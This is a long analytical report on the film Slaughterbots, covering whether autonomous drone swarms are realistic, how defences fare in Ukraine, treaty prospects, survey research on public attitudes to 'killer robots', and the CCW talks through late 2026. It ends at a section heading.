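In February 2018 Scharre partly agreed. Unknown attackers had just attacked a Russian air base in Syria with 13 homemade drones, and others had attacked an oil tanker in the Red Sea with three remote-controlled boats. He expected such attacks to grow and the drones to become more autonomous and eventually cooperate in swarms. But he did not think non-state groups would manage attacks large enough to justify the term "weapons of mass destruction".

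So far, Scharre's forecast has held up better than the film's. The table lists the swarms and group attacks that have figures. Its information on the 2026 demonstration comes from Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test*, which relies on the software company's account.

| Event | Size | Who chose the targets |
|---|---|---|
| Perdix test, United States, 2016 | 103 drones | No targets, as the drones were unarmed |
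| Attack on Russian air base, Syria, 2018 | 13 drones | The attackers |
| Test near Chasiv Yar, Ukraine, 2024 | 10 drones | Software, according to a drone developer |
| Attack on Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, 2026 | About 6 drones in the group | Software, near a place an operator had set |
| Demonstration in Florida, United States, 2026 | 3 targets hit at once | One human operator |

Companies routinely fly more than 3,000 quadcopters in formation for drone displays, as Russell notes, but those aircraft don't have to search for anything or evade anyone trying to shoot them down. Armies have produced cheap armed drones in great numbers, and engineers have built a few that pick their own targets, but nobody is known to have combined mass production with autonomous targeting on the film's scale.

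Combining them might not take long. According to Small Wars Journal, a software update can greatly expand what a weapon does a week after an army receives it. The film's price of $25 million was not absurd either. At about $500 for a drone and a few hundred more for its computer, that would buy around 30,000 drones. If defences stopped nine in ten and half the rest missed, 1,500 would still hit something. Those rates are only an illustration, but such an attack would be a massacre, even if it fell far short of killing half a city.

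Whether such a swarm counts as a weapon of mass destruction depends partly on how the term is defined. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point supports the label, partly on the grounds that swarms can't tell soldiers from civilians. The film's drones, by contrast, frighten people because they distinguish between targets very well, which lets their owners kill students for their opinions. Russell has warned that a swarm could kill every male aged 12 to 60 in a city, or everyone in an ethnic group.

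### Would defences stop them?

The chief executive in the film says nothing can stop the drones. When Crowder asked whether this was just a sales pitch, Russell answered, "Well, of course, he would say that", but he knew of no effective defence. The US Navy had a laser that could burn down one fairly large drone at a time, which would not help much against a swarm.

Scharre called the idea that people would be helpless against such drones a "farce". The US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack and trap small drones, and chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. Scharre thought defenders could also stop the larger drones that break through walls by putting up several layers of defense.

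Russell and colleagues replied by citing the Blitz, Germany's bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. Britain had strong reason to find a defence, but after nine months and 40,000 bomber sorties its countermeasures were still no more than 1.5 per cent effective. The example shows that a defence can come too late for many people, but leaves open whether one will eventually come.

The war in Ukraine is much better evidence than either argument. Choussat says very few drones get past the jammers, microwave weapons, missiles, automatic cannons, interceptor drones and nets. The nets are similar to chicken wire, which partly supports Scharre. But according to the same essay, the few drones that get through cause most of the casualties, so the defences clearly don't make anyone safe. They can also cost far more than the weapons they stop. The United States has spent millions of dollars intercepting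 Iranian Shahed drones that cost tens of thousands.

Autonomy weakens jamming, one of the main defences against drones. Jammers cut the link between a drone and its pilot, but the drones in Zaporizhzhia flew without one. A drone that navigates using images of the ground may not need satellite navigation either. Defenders then have to hit the drone, damage its electronics or put something in its way, which is harder when protecting a whole city than a trench.

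The film's victims are in a legislature and a university, not on a front line, and most such places have very little protection. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026) found that the number of violent extremist plots involving drones rose sharply over five years, and that domestic defences did not match the threat. It recommends several layers of protection, as Scharre does. Russell objected in 2017 that defences would have to be in place almost everywhere someone might attack, and this still seems right for civilians.

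### Would a treaty help?

Scharre argued that a ban would not stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, because the technology was already too common. He also doubted that a ban would cover the drones in the film, since they are fairly good at hitting only their intended targets.

Russell had already accepted part of the first point, telling Crowder that terrorists could make small quantities of the drones. But anyone attacking with a few dozen, he said, might as well use human pilots. Autonomy becomes useful to them with tens of thousands of drones, which somebody has to manufacture, and a treaty could keep that many off the market.

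Russell and colleagues feared that without a ban, armies would order such drones in bulk and terrorists would get some of them, perhaps for less than the price of an AK-47. They estimated that Islamic State's budget of about $2 billion in 2015 could have bought millions. That assumes someone would have sold them the drones, and that the group would have spent most of its money on drones instead of fighters and territory. Scharre's doubts about whether terrorists could organise such an attack are reasonable, since storing, charging and launching a million drones unnoticed is harder than buying them.

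Russell's model for a treaty is the Chemical Weapons Convention. Recipes for chemical weapons are easy to find, but no country mass-produces them any more, and chemical companies have to check who their customers are and report large orders. Russell and colleagues therefore said Scharre's pessimism about bans was inconsistent with history.

The comparison is weaker for drones than for nerve gas. Farmers and photographers buy drones, and the Nvidia computer in the Russian weapon costs a few hundred dollars. According to Semafor, the computer is not for sale in Russia but is available from resellers. Armies would also keep making piloted drones, which a treaty on autonomous weapons would allow, and could later add software to make them autonomous. A treaty would therefore have to control how armies use drones more than which drones exist. It could still discourage armies from perfecting the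 software and selling it, so terrorists would have to develop more of it themselves.

Enforcement would depend on finding out what a drone had done. In the film, nobody knows who carried out the attacks. Small Wars Journal warns that autonomous weapons may leave no operator's logs or video, making violations easier to deny. But in Zaporizhzhia, investigators learned a good deal from some drones that failed to explode, because their computers were readable. An army that expected inspections would presumably encrypt the computers in later drones.

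Russell has also considered a more limited ban. In late 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston, where they discussed a minimum weight and explosive charge. States would give up small anti-personnel weapons but keep autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. The model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams. Russell thought a limited ban would be better than nothing, but worried that it would make it acceptable for machines to decide whom to kill and that manufacturers would keep pushing for smaller weapons. Such a ban would cover the drones in *Slaughterbots* but might well permit the larger ones that have killed people in Ukraine.

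### The sequel and later films

FLI released *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()* on 30 November 2021, shortly before the CCW's sixth Review Conference. The film shows more attacks on civilians, in a world where any group that wants to kill particular people can get the weapons. It had more than two million views on YouTube within about a week.

In its press release, FLI said that critics had called the first film unrealistic but that slaughterbots had since appeared on the battlefield. Its main evidence was a UN report on Libya, which said that Kargu-2 drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in 2020. The word "remotely" leaves some doubt about how independently the drones acted. If the Ukrainian test of 2024 happened, Small Wars Journal considers it the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people, which implies that the Libyan case does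 not count.

With the sequel, FLI asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, an idea it took from the ICRC's proposals. This was more specific than Russell's warning at the end of the first film against letting machines choose to kill. Navies could keep the Phalanx gun, because it shoots at missiles. The ban would cover the film's drones however accurately they chose their victims, which answers Scharre's objection that a ban might not apply to them.

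A ban on targeting people would not clearly cover the drone in Zaporizhzhia, though, because its software was apparently looking for propane tanks. The ICRC's other proposals are more relevant. They would prohibit autonomous weapons whose behaviour is highly unpredictable and require human control over the rest, for example by limiting where they operate and what they attack.

FLI's later films are less dramatic. In March 2024 it released a short video, *The urgent fight to stop Slaughterbots*, in which it asked viewers whether their country would support binding rules. On 6 October 2026, a few weeks before the seventh Review Conference, it released the documentary *Will We Let AI Kill People?* free worldwide. The documentary follows the people trying to get a treaty and has no fictional massacre. FLI calls it "tense, sometimes absurd and deeply human".

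FLI now says on its website that slaughterbots "are here", defining them as any weapons that use AI to identify, select and kill people without human intervention. By that definition, the claim is true if Kokhanovskyy's account of the 2024 test is accurate. But someone who remembers the film will probably picture thousands of palm-sized drones that recognize their victims' faces, and those have not arrived.

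## Do such films and the phrase "killer robots" change public opinion?

The phrase "killer robots" seems to make little difference to what people think of autonomous weapons. Americans who read it in a survey gave much the same answers as those who read a drier description. Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of *Slaughterbots*, so its effect on viewers is unknown. Polls had already found widespread opposition to autonomous weapons before the film came out. But this opposition is less firm than campaigners suggest, because many people will choose an autonomous weapon when told that it makes fewer mistakes than a human pilot.

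### The wording test

Critics have accused the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots of using its name to scare people, while some sympathisers worry that the name makes a serious subject sound silly. Charli Carpenter tested both ideas in a 2013 YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, which she described on the politics blog Duck of Minerva. She asked half the respondents about autonomous weapons in dry military language and the other half about "lethal robots". She then asked what they thought of a campaign against the weapons, described to half of them as "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons" and to the other half as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

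The answers were almost the same, and the small differences fell within the margin of error. A majority opposed the weapons whichever words Carpenter used, and nearly 40 per cent of all respondents were "strongly opposed". A majority also liked the idea of a ban campaign under either name. With 500 people in each group, chance can easily produce a gap of about six percentage points, so the test rules out a large effect but could have missed a real shift of three or four points.

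The survey also measured only the effect of reading the phrase once in a questionnaire. A name can help a campaign without changing anyone's opinion if it gets journalists to write about the subject, and Carpenter thought "killer robots" had done that.

Carpenter and Kevin Young published a journal article on the question in 2018 and summarised it for the political science website Good Authority. They again used a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and found that the phrase "killer robots" did not make people more opposed to autonomous weapons, even after adjusting for other influences on attitudes. This may not be independent confirmation. They call the earlier result an exploratory analysis, so both accounts could easily concern the same 1,000 people.

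### Do science-fiction fans oppose the weapons more?

In their 2018 article, Young and Carpenter also tested for priming, the effect that a reminder just before a question can have on people's answers. They gave respondents a list of popular films and television series, several of which featured killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half the sample got this list before the questions about autonomous weapons and half afterwards. If thinking about such films turned people against the weapons, the group that saw the list first should have been more opposed.

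Across the whole sample, the order made no significant difference. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, but only the most devoted viewers opposed them more strongly when the list came first, and there were too few of these viewers to affect the overall result.

The link between watching these films and opposing the weapons does not show that the films caused the opposition. Young and Carpenter did not control who watched *The Terminator*, and people who already distrust machines may enjoy films in which machines go out of control. An interest in technology could also lead someone both to watch more science fiction and to read more about military robots. Knowledge does seem to matter, since opposition in the 2013 survey was concentrated among highly educated people, well-informed people and members of the military, according to openDemocracy's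 *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*.

The order of the questions is better evidence, because the researchers controlled it. If fans who saw the list first were more opposed than fans who saw it last, the reminder probably had an effect. But this would be an effect of remembering films, not of watching them. The difference also appeared in a small group after the full sample had shown none, and researchers who look at enough small groups will sometimes find a difference by chance. Someone would need to repeat the result before anyone relied on it.

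A picture of the Terminator next to a news article is a similar kind of reminder, so it probably doesn't make most readers more hostile to autonomous weapons. Russell complained that such pictures mislead people about what the danger is. He could still be right, because the survey did not test what people understood. When respondents explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. They gave moral, philosophical and tactical reasons, though they could have picked up some of those from films without realising it.

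### What have pollsters asked?

Campaigners have a legal reason to care about polls. The Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague Convention of 1899, appeals to the principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers. Human Rights Watch argues that fully autonomous weapons would violate both. Lawyers disagree about what the public conscience is, but a poll showing that most people object to a weapon is obvious evidence for campaigners to cite.

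The campaign's best-known poll appeared in Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of...* (2019). Ipsos, a market research company, surveyed 18,795 adults online in November and December 2018. It first explained that the UN was reviewing weapons that "would be capable of independently selecting targets and attacking those targets without human intervention", unlike current drones. It then asked how they felt about "the use of such lethal autonomous weapons systems in war". Sixty-one per cent were opposed, 22 per cent were in favour and 17 per cent were unsure. The table shows the results for some of the countries.

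| Country | Oppose | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 78% | 12% |
| South Korea | 74% | 15% |
| Germany | 72% | 14% |
| China | 60% | 32% |
| Russia | 59% | 18% |
| Great Britain | 54% | 21% |
| United States | 52% | 24% |
| Israel | 41% | 41% |
| India | 37% | 50% |

Ipsos warns that its samples in ten of the countries, including China, India, Russia and Turkey, were richer and better connected than the general population. There is also little sign that governments follow the poll results. Opposition was highest in Turkey, but its government has told the CCW that the talks should not lead to a binding instrument.

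The question did not contain the words "killer robots", so the campaign's name cannot have inflated the result directly. But it mentioned a UN review, which may have suggested to people that something was wrong. It also left out what the weapons would be for and what an army would use instead. Taken literally, its description covers the Phalanx gun, which shoots down missiles, although few respondents can have been thinking of that. When Ipsos asked opponents why they objected, 66 per cent said that machines should not be allowed to kill, 54 per cent that the weapons would be unaccountable and 45 per cent that they might fail technically.

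In January 2017, ten months before the release of *Slaughterbots*, Ipsos found 56 per cent opposed, five points fewer than in the poll taken after the film. The film may not explain the rise, because the campaign was also active and in the news throughout that period, and the two polls may not have covered the same countries. Opposition then stopped rising while the film's audience kept growing. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), which used the same wording with 20,505 adults in 28 countries, again found 61 per cent opposed. People under 35, who presumably watch more online video than older people, were less opposed (54 per cent) than people aged 50 to 74 (69 per cent).

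Campaigners have presented these figures fairly accurately. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) put opposition in the last poll at 62 per cent instead of 61. It also put opposition among those with a firm opinion at 75 per cent, which is correct but leaves out the many people who were unsure.

In October 2019, YouGov surveyed people in ten European countries for the campaign. According to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), 73 per cent of respondents said their own country "should work towards an international ban" on these weapons. Human Rights Watch noted at the time that none of the ten governments was working for new international law on the subject.

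Ipsos also ran the newest large survey, but academic researchers commissioned it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the responses of 9,000 people surveyed in January 2026, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and five EU countries (Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Finland). Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". The lowest-rated use in every country was an AI-controlled "defense system" that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention", but its average rating was below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom (3.89).

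In 2018, 72 per cent of Germans were opposed, so opinion appears to have changed a lot, but the new question is also much gentler. It describes a defensive system, as Jungherr and colleagues point out, and its targets are "enemy units", which could be empty vehicles. Russia's invasion of Ukraine may well have made Europeans more willing to accept such weapons, but without a recent poll that repeats the old wording, it is impossible to say how much opinion has changed.

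Jungherr and colleagues also found that people who thought AI was risky for society were slightly *more* willing to accept the autonomous system than other people were. On a standardised scale, where numbers further from zero mean a stronger link, the association with support was 0.19 for seeing AI as risky, 0.74 for believing that AI benefits society, and −0.17 for a principled objection to machines that kill. They suggest that some people regard AI as dangerous and conclude that their own army needs it because rival armies will have it. These are correlations, with the same weakness as the link between science fiction and opposition. If the explanation is right, a viewer who believes everything in *Slaughterbots* might support a treaty or might want their country to build the drones first.

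### Does opposition survive a good argument for the weapons?

In 2016 Carpenter argued publicly about this with Michael Horowitz, a political scientist then at the University of Pennsylvania. Horowitz had run an online experiment with Americans the year before. Some answered a plain question much like Carpenter's, and 48 per cent opposed autonomous weapons, 38 per cent supported them and 15 per cent were unsure. Others first read a description of the circumstances. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that support was 61 per cent when the weapons would protect American soldiers and work better than the alternatives, and 41 per cent when they were for attack and worked no better.

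Horowitz concluded that opposition depended on context, and that it was therefore too early to say that autonomous weapons offended the public conscience.

Carpenter objected in another post on Duck of Minerva that researchers can get almost any answer they like by asking leading questions, so the best guide to what people think is what they say before anyone has primed them. She also thought the experiment favoured the weapons. Horowitz had asked people to imagine that the weapons saved soldiers' lives, but not that they malfunctioned or killed civilians, which were among the fears people had raised in her own survey.

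Her last objection was that Horowitz had measured the wrong thing. Conscience is supposed to restrain people when doing wrong would be useful, so people who accept a weapon because it is useful may still have a moral objection to it. She compared this with torture. Support rises when a survey describes a case in which torture would stop a bomb, but most Americans opposed torture throughout George W. Bush's presidency. She added that 50 per cent of Horowitz's respondents were still strongly opposed after reading the favourable descriptions. That is hard to reconcile with 61 per cent support in the most favourable case, so her figure probably describes some other group.

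Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that he had claimed only to test how firm the opposition was, not to measure the public conscience. Some of his respondents had read that the weapons were no more effective than others. He left out a scenario in which they were less effective because Carpenter had already shown that most people disliked the weapons, and he expected bad news to increase that dislike. Opposition that held up against the best case for the weapons would have been strong evidence for the campaign.

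He also doubted that a neutral question exists. Someone who opposes autonomous weapons in a poll may oppose weapons in general. Most people know little about the subject and have hardly thought about it, so they may be making up an opinion on the spot. In practice they will hear about such weapons from politicians, officers and campaigners, who will all describe them in a way that suits their case.

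In a comment under the shorter version of Horowitz's reply, Carpenter said she objected to what he had inferred about the Martens Clause, not to such experiments in themselves. In her view, he had asked people to set aside their consciences while they answered his questions.

Carpenter's legal argument was stronger. If the clause refers to people's moral beliefs, it matters why they hold a view, and Horowitz did not ask participants for their reasons. But his result is more useful for judging what advocacy can do. A government that wants autonomous weapons will say that they protect its soldiers, and the experiment suggests that many citizens will then accept them. Campaigners would respond, but participants in the experiment did not hear their response. *Slaughterbots* shows roughly the scenario that Horowitz left out, in which the weapons work perfectly and fall into the wrong hands.

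### What if the machine makes fewer mistakes?

In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, the Prague-based peace researchers Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka test a more specific argument. In June 2022 they gave 999 American adults a story about a UN-backed operation against the Islamist group Boko Haram in Nigeria. In the story, a commander learns of a suspected training camp in a village and can send either a drone with a human pilot or one whose software picks the target. Either drone might mistake civilians for insurgents. The respondents had to say which they would prefer.

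The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups and varied what each group read about the risk of hitting civilians. They report that 7 per cent of the group given no information on risk chose the autonomous drone. The other percentages in the table are approximate conversions from the reported odds ratios between groups.

| What respondents read about the risk | People | Chose the autonomous drone |
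|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 216 | 7% |
| Both drones carry the same risk | 202 | about 13% |
| Same risk, and officers will answer for unlawful deaths | 189 | about the same as the group above |
| Autonomous drone's risk is slightly lower | 188 | about 61% |
| Autonomous drone's risk is much lower | 204 | about 66% |

A small advantage in accuracy therefore turned a tiny minority into a majority. Making the advantage much larger added little, and the difference between the last two groups could easily be due to chance. About a third of people still chose the human pilot after reading that this would put many more civilians at risk.

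The jump is surprising because two thirds of opponents in the Ipsos polls said that machines should not be allowed to kill, an objection that applies whatever the error rate. The Prague researchers' other results suggest that many people also assume machines are less accurate. When a separate group of 300 Americans read the story without any figures, they guessed on average that the autonomous drone had a 55 per cent chance of misidentifying its target, compared with 37 per cent for the piloted one. In the main experiment, many of those who preferred a pilot said that a person could tell civilians from fighters better than a computer.

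Accountability mattered less than campaigners might expect. In another survey, of 1,037 Americans, 57 per cent thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally responsible for civilians killed by an autonomous drone. But people who thought so were no more likely than others to reject the drone. Promising that officers would be held responsible for unlawful deaths did not increase support for it either, though respondents may not have believed the promise.

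The researchers also tested whether concern about human dignity affected views of the autonomous drone. A month after the main experiment, they surveyed 836 of the respondents again, asking whether even terrorists deserve to be treated with dignity, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and what they thought of a machine that would carry out executions in prisons. Those who cared more about dignity were somewhat more likely to oppose the drone, but the researchers call the evidence for this limited.

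The 7 per cent figure is not comparable with the 22 per cent support in the Ipsos poll, because it comes from a survey in which respondents had to choose one of two drones for a strike that would happen anyway. Someone who opposes both may pick the one that kills fewer civilians. Respondents also had to accept the risk figures as given. In a real debate, campaigners would dispute an army's figures, as they did when armies said that only 1 per cent of M85 bomblets failed.

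Most of these experiments used American respondents and a terrorist enemy, which might make people unusually tolerant of these weapons. The Prague team and Anja Dahlmann have since run a version in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, with either a terrorist group or an aggressive state as the enemy. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a summary by the Prague team's research centre, PRCP, says that information about risk had similar effects in all four countries and that the type of enemy made no significant difference. Support was highest in China.

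Not everyone can be persuaded this way. Jungherr and colleagues cite newer work by Horowitz and Sarah Maxey, who found that some opponents believe on moral grounds that people should make life-and-death decisions, while others would change their minds if the weapons worked well enough. The third of Americans who refused the much safer drone may belong mostly to the first group. A film like *Immoral Code*, which makes the moral case, might strengthen their conviction, but nobody has tested that either.

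### What can fiction change?

A sentence in a questionnaire is a weak substitute for an eight-minute film with music and actors that shows students being killed. Fiction can affect people's politics. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments with dystopian stories, which are set in frightening and usually oppressive societies. People exposed to them became more willing to say that radical political action could be justified. Contrary to what many critics of the genre had assumed, the stories did not reduce people's trust in government or their belief that they could influence it.

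This is good evidence that a story can shift political attitudes, because the researchers decided who was exposed to what, but it is not evidence about autonomous weapons. A story in which people rebel against a cruel government more or less demonstrates that rebellion can be right, and viewers may have accepted that without changing their minds about any particular policy. *Slaughterbots* shows no rebellion, and its request comes from Russell, who speaks to the camera at the end. The research leaves open the more relevant question of whether such an appeal works better after viewers have watched a massacre than on its own.

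In another experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) asked a nationally representative sample about developing, funding and banning AI in general. People who read a text presenting AI as social progress supported it more than people who read one presenting it as a Pandora's box. A short argument about where a technology is heading therefore affected support, unlike the phrase "killer robots". The film makes that kind of argument too, so Carpenter's null result on the phrase is not a good reason to think the film has no effect.

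Researchers know relatively little about whether stories about AI influence the public, according to *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode et al., 2024).

### How to test *Slaughterbots*

The experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers would recruit people in several countries, preferably including some whose governments resist a treaty, such as the United States and India, and assign them at random to one of four groups:

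- The first would watch *Slaughterbots*.
- The second would watch a plain factual video of the same length that made the same claims.
- The third would watch something unrelated, such as a film about gardening.
- The fourth would watch *Slaughterbots* and then read the best short case for autonomous weapons, including the argument that they protect soldiers.

Comparing the first group with the third would show whether the film changes opinions, and comparing it with the second would show whether the drama has any effect beyond that of the facts. The fourth group would show whether the film's effect lasts once people have heard the opposing arguments.

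Everyone would then answer the old Ipsos question, so that the researchers could compare the results with the polls. Respondents should also say whether their country ought to join a ban that Russia and China rejected, and whether its army ought to build such weapons. Their answers about building the weapons would show whether the film makes some viewers want the drones. At the end, respondents could be invited to write to their member of parliament or Congress, which takes more effort than clicking "strongly oppose". The researchers should wait until last to ask who had already seen the film, because asking this first would influence people's other answers.

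A month later, they would ask the main questions again without mentioning the film. An effect that had disappeared by then would be of little use to a campaign that has sought a treaty since 2013.

The groups would have to be larger than Carpenter's. Researchers need nearly 1,500 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in opposition from 60 to 65 per cent. Groups of 500 give the same chance only for a change of about nine points. The Prague researchers kept 84 per cent of their respondents for a month. At that rate, the experiment would have to start with about 7,000 people in each country, far fewer than Ipsos surveyed in total for the campaign in 2018.

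An experiment that paid respondents to watch the film to the end would probably overstate its effect in ordinary life. The Future of Life Institute could address this with its next film by advertising it in some randomly chosen cities and not in others, and paying a polling company to ask the same question in all of them.

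## What have the autonomous-weapons talks produced since 2013?

The talks have produced eleven general principles, a report on how the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, and an agreement to write a further document by 2028. None of this creates new legal obligations. Governments have expanded the mandate for the talks slowly. They agreed in 2013 to "discuss" the subject, in 2023 to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument, and in November 2026 to "elaborate" the instrument itself. They have never agreed to "negotiate", although a majority of the CCW's members now want to.

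### From informal meetings to guiding principles

In November 2013, seven months after David Wreckham's walk across Parliament Square, the CCW's members asked their chair to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, its task was "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area. Every member agreed easily because the meeting had no power to decide anything. The experts met in May 2014 and again in 2015 and 2016. At the first meeting, five governments called for a ban: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan.

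The Review Conference of December 2016 created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), as recorded in the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016). Any CCW member can take part, and the group can recommend action to the other members. Its first session, planned for August 2017, was cancelled because some members had not paid their dues. When the group met that November, France and Germany suggested a middle course, a political declaration that people must stay in control of lethal force. By then campaigners counted 22 countries in favour of a ban.

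In August 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile made the first formal proposal for a treaty, asking the CCW to negotiate a binding instrument to keep meaningful human control over weapons. Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States opposed the idea, and the group's discussions continued. In April 2018, China had said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them, and it defined them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify.

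In November 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles. These affirm that international humanitarian law (the laws of war) applies to autonomous weapons, that states must check whether new weapons are legal, and that people remain responsible because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". They also ask states to consider the risk of terrorists getting such weapons, and not to hold back peaceful technology. Another principle is that policymakers should not anthropomorphise the technology, which conflicted slightly with one campaign's use of a humanoid mascot.

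Nobody blocked the principles, probably because no government had to change anything to accept them. States that wanted a treaty could treat the principles as a foundation for one, while those that didn't could cite them as evidence that existing law was enough.

### December 2021 and the mandate of 2023

By the Review Conference of December 2021, dozens of governments wanted to start negotiating. India, Russia and the United States were the most prominent opponents. The United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead, while Russia maintained that existing law was sufficient. The conference could not resolve the disagreement and gave the GGE only two more weeks of meetings, one in March 2022 and one in July (United Nations, 2022).

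That July, seven European governments, including France and Germany, suggested a compromise. States would give up autonomous weapons that no army could use lawfully and regulate the rest, for example by limiting where and how long they operate. This "two-tier" approach fell short of the total ban that campaigners had first asked for, and many governments have since adopted some version of it. It also avoided the argument about legal form, because governments could make both promises in either a treaty or a political declaration.

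The members avoided that argument again in the next mandate, in November 2023, by telling the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). An "instrument" can be a treaty or a list of voluntary guidelines. The elements were to be material for its text, such as a description of the weapons and the measures states should take.

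The Government of the Netherlands, whose ambassador chaired the GGE on LAWS, noted that the group had never before had a three-year mandate. The members asked the group to finish by the end of 2026, preferably a year earlier, but it missed the earlier date. It opened its December 2025 draft with a warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so any government could still reopen a paragraph that the others thought was settled.

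The CCW's annual meeting that November lasted only 31 minutes, though it could have dealt with some of the disagreements. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks closely, says the meeting's president had been nominated on the understanding that it would be short. Delegates skipped the general debate and set the dates for 2026.

### What did the September 2026 report say?

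The GGE adopted its report at the end of its last session. The chair later gave the date as 4 September, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026), while Human Rights Watch says the meeting ran into the early hours of 5 September.

The most detailed account of its contents comes from a Japanese news site, in 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The report's description of an autonomous weapon closely follows the draft of December 2025. It excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing. To comply with the laws of war, states should:

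- keep the weapons under a responsible human chain of command;
- set appropriate limits on the scale of an operation, the types of target, the duration and the area;
- make sure, where feasible, that someone can switch the weapon off or disable it;
- guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too much.

This is more specific than the 2019 principles. An army that followed it could not release a weapon over a city for a week to attack whatever it found. But "appropriate" and "feasible" leave most of the judgement to the army. The report also repeats that responsibility cannot pass to a machine, which governments had accepted seven years earlier.

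According to Human Rights Watch, Russia and the United States insisted on changes to provisions that had wide support. Earlier drafts referred to international law as a whole, but the final text refers only to humanitarian law, so it leaves out human rights law, which also applies in peacetime. The text no longer mentions ethics, the design and development of weapons, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Traceability would have mattered in a case like Zaporizhzhia, where investigators depended on an unencrypted computer.

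According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC's main complaint was that the group had mostly restated general principles and failed to agree on what to prohibit. The ICRC named two missing bans, one on autonomous weapons that target people and one on those whose behaviour users can't predict. The report omitted the second despite its broad support.

Human Rights Watch nevertheless considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. That view is reasonable, because negotiators could have restored the missing bans. But it also suited the organization, which wanted negotiations to start in November and had no better text to offer.

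### How many governments want a treaty?

Campaigners have counted supporting states since the talks began, but what they count as support has changed. Their total of countries calling for a ban rose from five in 2014 to 22 in late 2017 and 30 by August 2020. They later asked for a "legally binding instrument", which more governments could support because it could ban some weapons and regulate others. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's draft. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, including 70 CCW members, the first time that supporters made up a majority of the convention's members.

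The UN General Assembly has also voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The table gives the votes in its disarmament committee, where every UN member has a seat. The full Assembly votes again a few weeks later, usually with similar results.

| Year | Main request | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A UN report on governments' views | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | Informal consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 |
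| 2025 | The CCW should finish its elements with a view to future negotiations | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | The CCW should "advance to negotiations on an instrument" | 163 | 5 | 9 |

Support held up over these four years even as the requests became more demanding. Voting for negotiations three weeks before a conference that could start them is somewhat harder than voting for a report.

The opposition changed more. Russia and Belarus voted against all four resolutions, and India voted against the first. The United States supported the resolutions in 2023 and 2024 but has opposed them since 2025. On 29 October 2026, Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States cast the five votes against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). China abstained.

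A vote for one of these resolutions does not commit a government to a treaty, because the Assembly can recommend negotiations but can't require them. The United States voted for the 1996 resolution that urged a ban on landmines and then refused to sign the ban. The 2026 resolution also called for negotiations on "an instrument" without requiring it to be binding. Japan, for instance, told the UN in 2024 that it wanted "effective rules" rather than legally binding provisions, and it could have voted for this text without changing its position.

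Halfway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a much lower figure. The 98 and the 163 are easier to reconcile than they look, because many of the countries that vote in the General Assembly don't belong to the CCW. Of the convention's 128 members, the Holy See and Palestine have no vote in the Assembly, four voted against the resolution and China abstained, so at most 121 can have voted in favour. At least 42 of the 163 votes must therefore have come from outside the convention. The 67 UN members outside it can have supplied at most 66, because North Korea voted no. Between 97 and 121 CCW members therefore voted in favour.

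So the two counts may differ very little once they cover the same countries. Any remaining difference probably comes from governments that want a non-binding instrument or that said nothing in Geneva.

The campaign's headline that 98 states "support" a binding instrument also needs a small correction, because JURIST describes them as supporting one or being open to negotiating one. A government that is open to negotiating may still withdraw when it sees the text. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) repeats a Swissinfo report that nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiating a binding ban. That supports the size of the campaign's count but doesn't confirm every country on its list.

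### The rival plans for November

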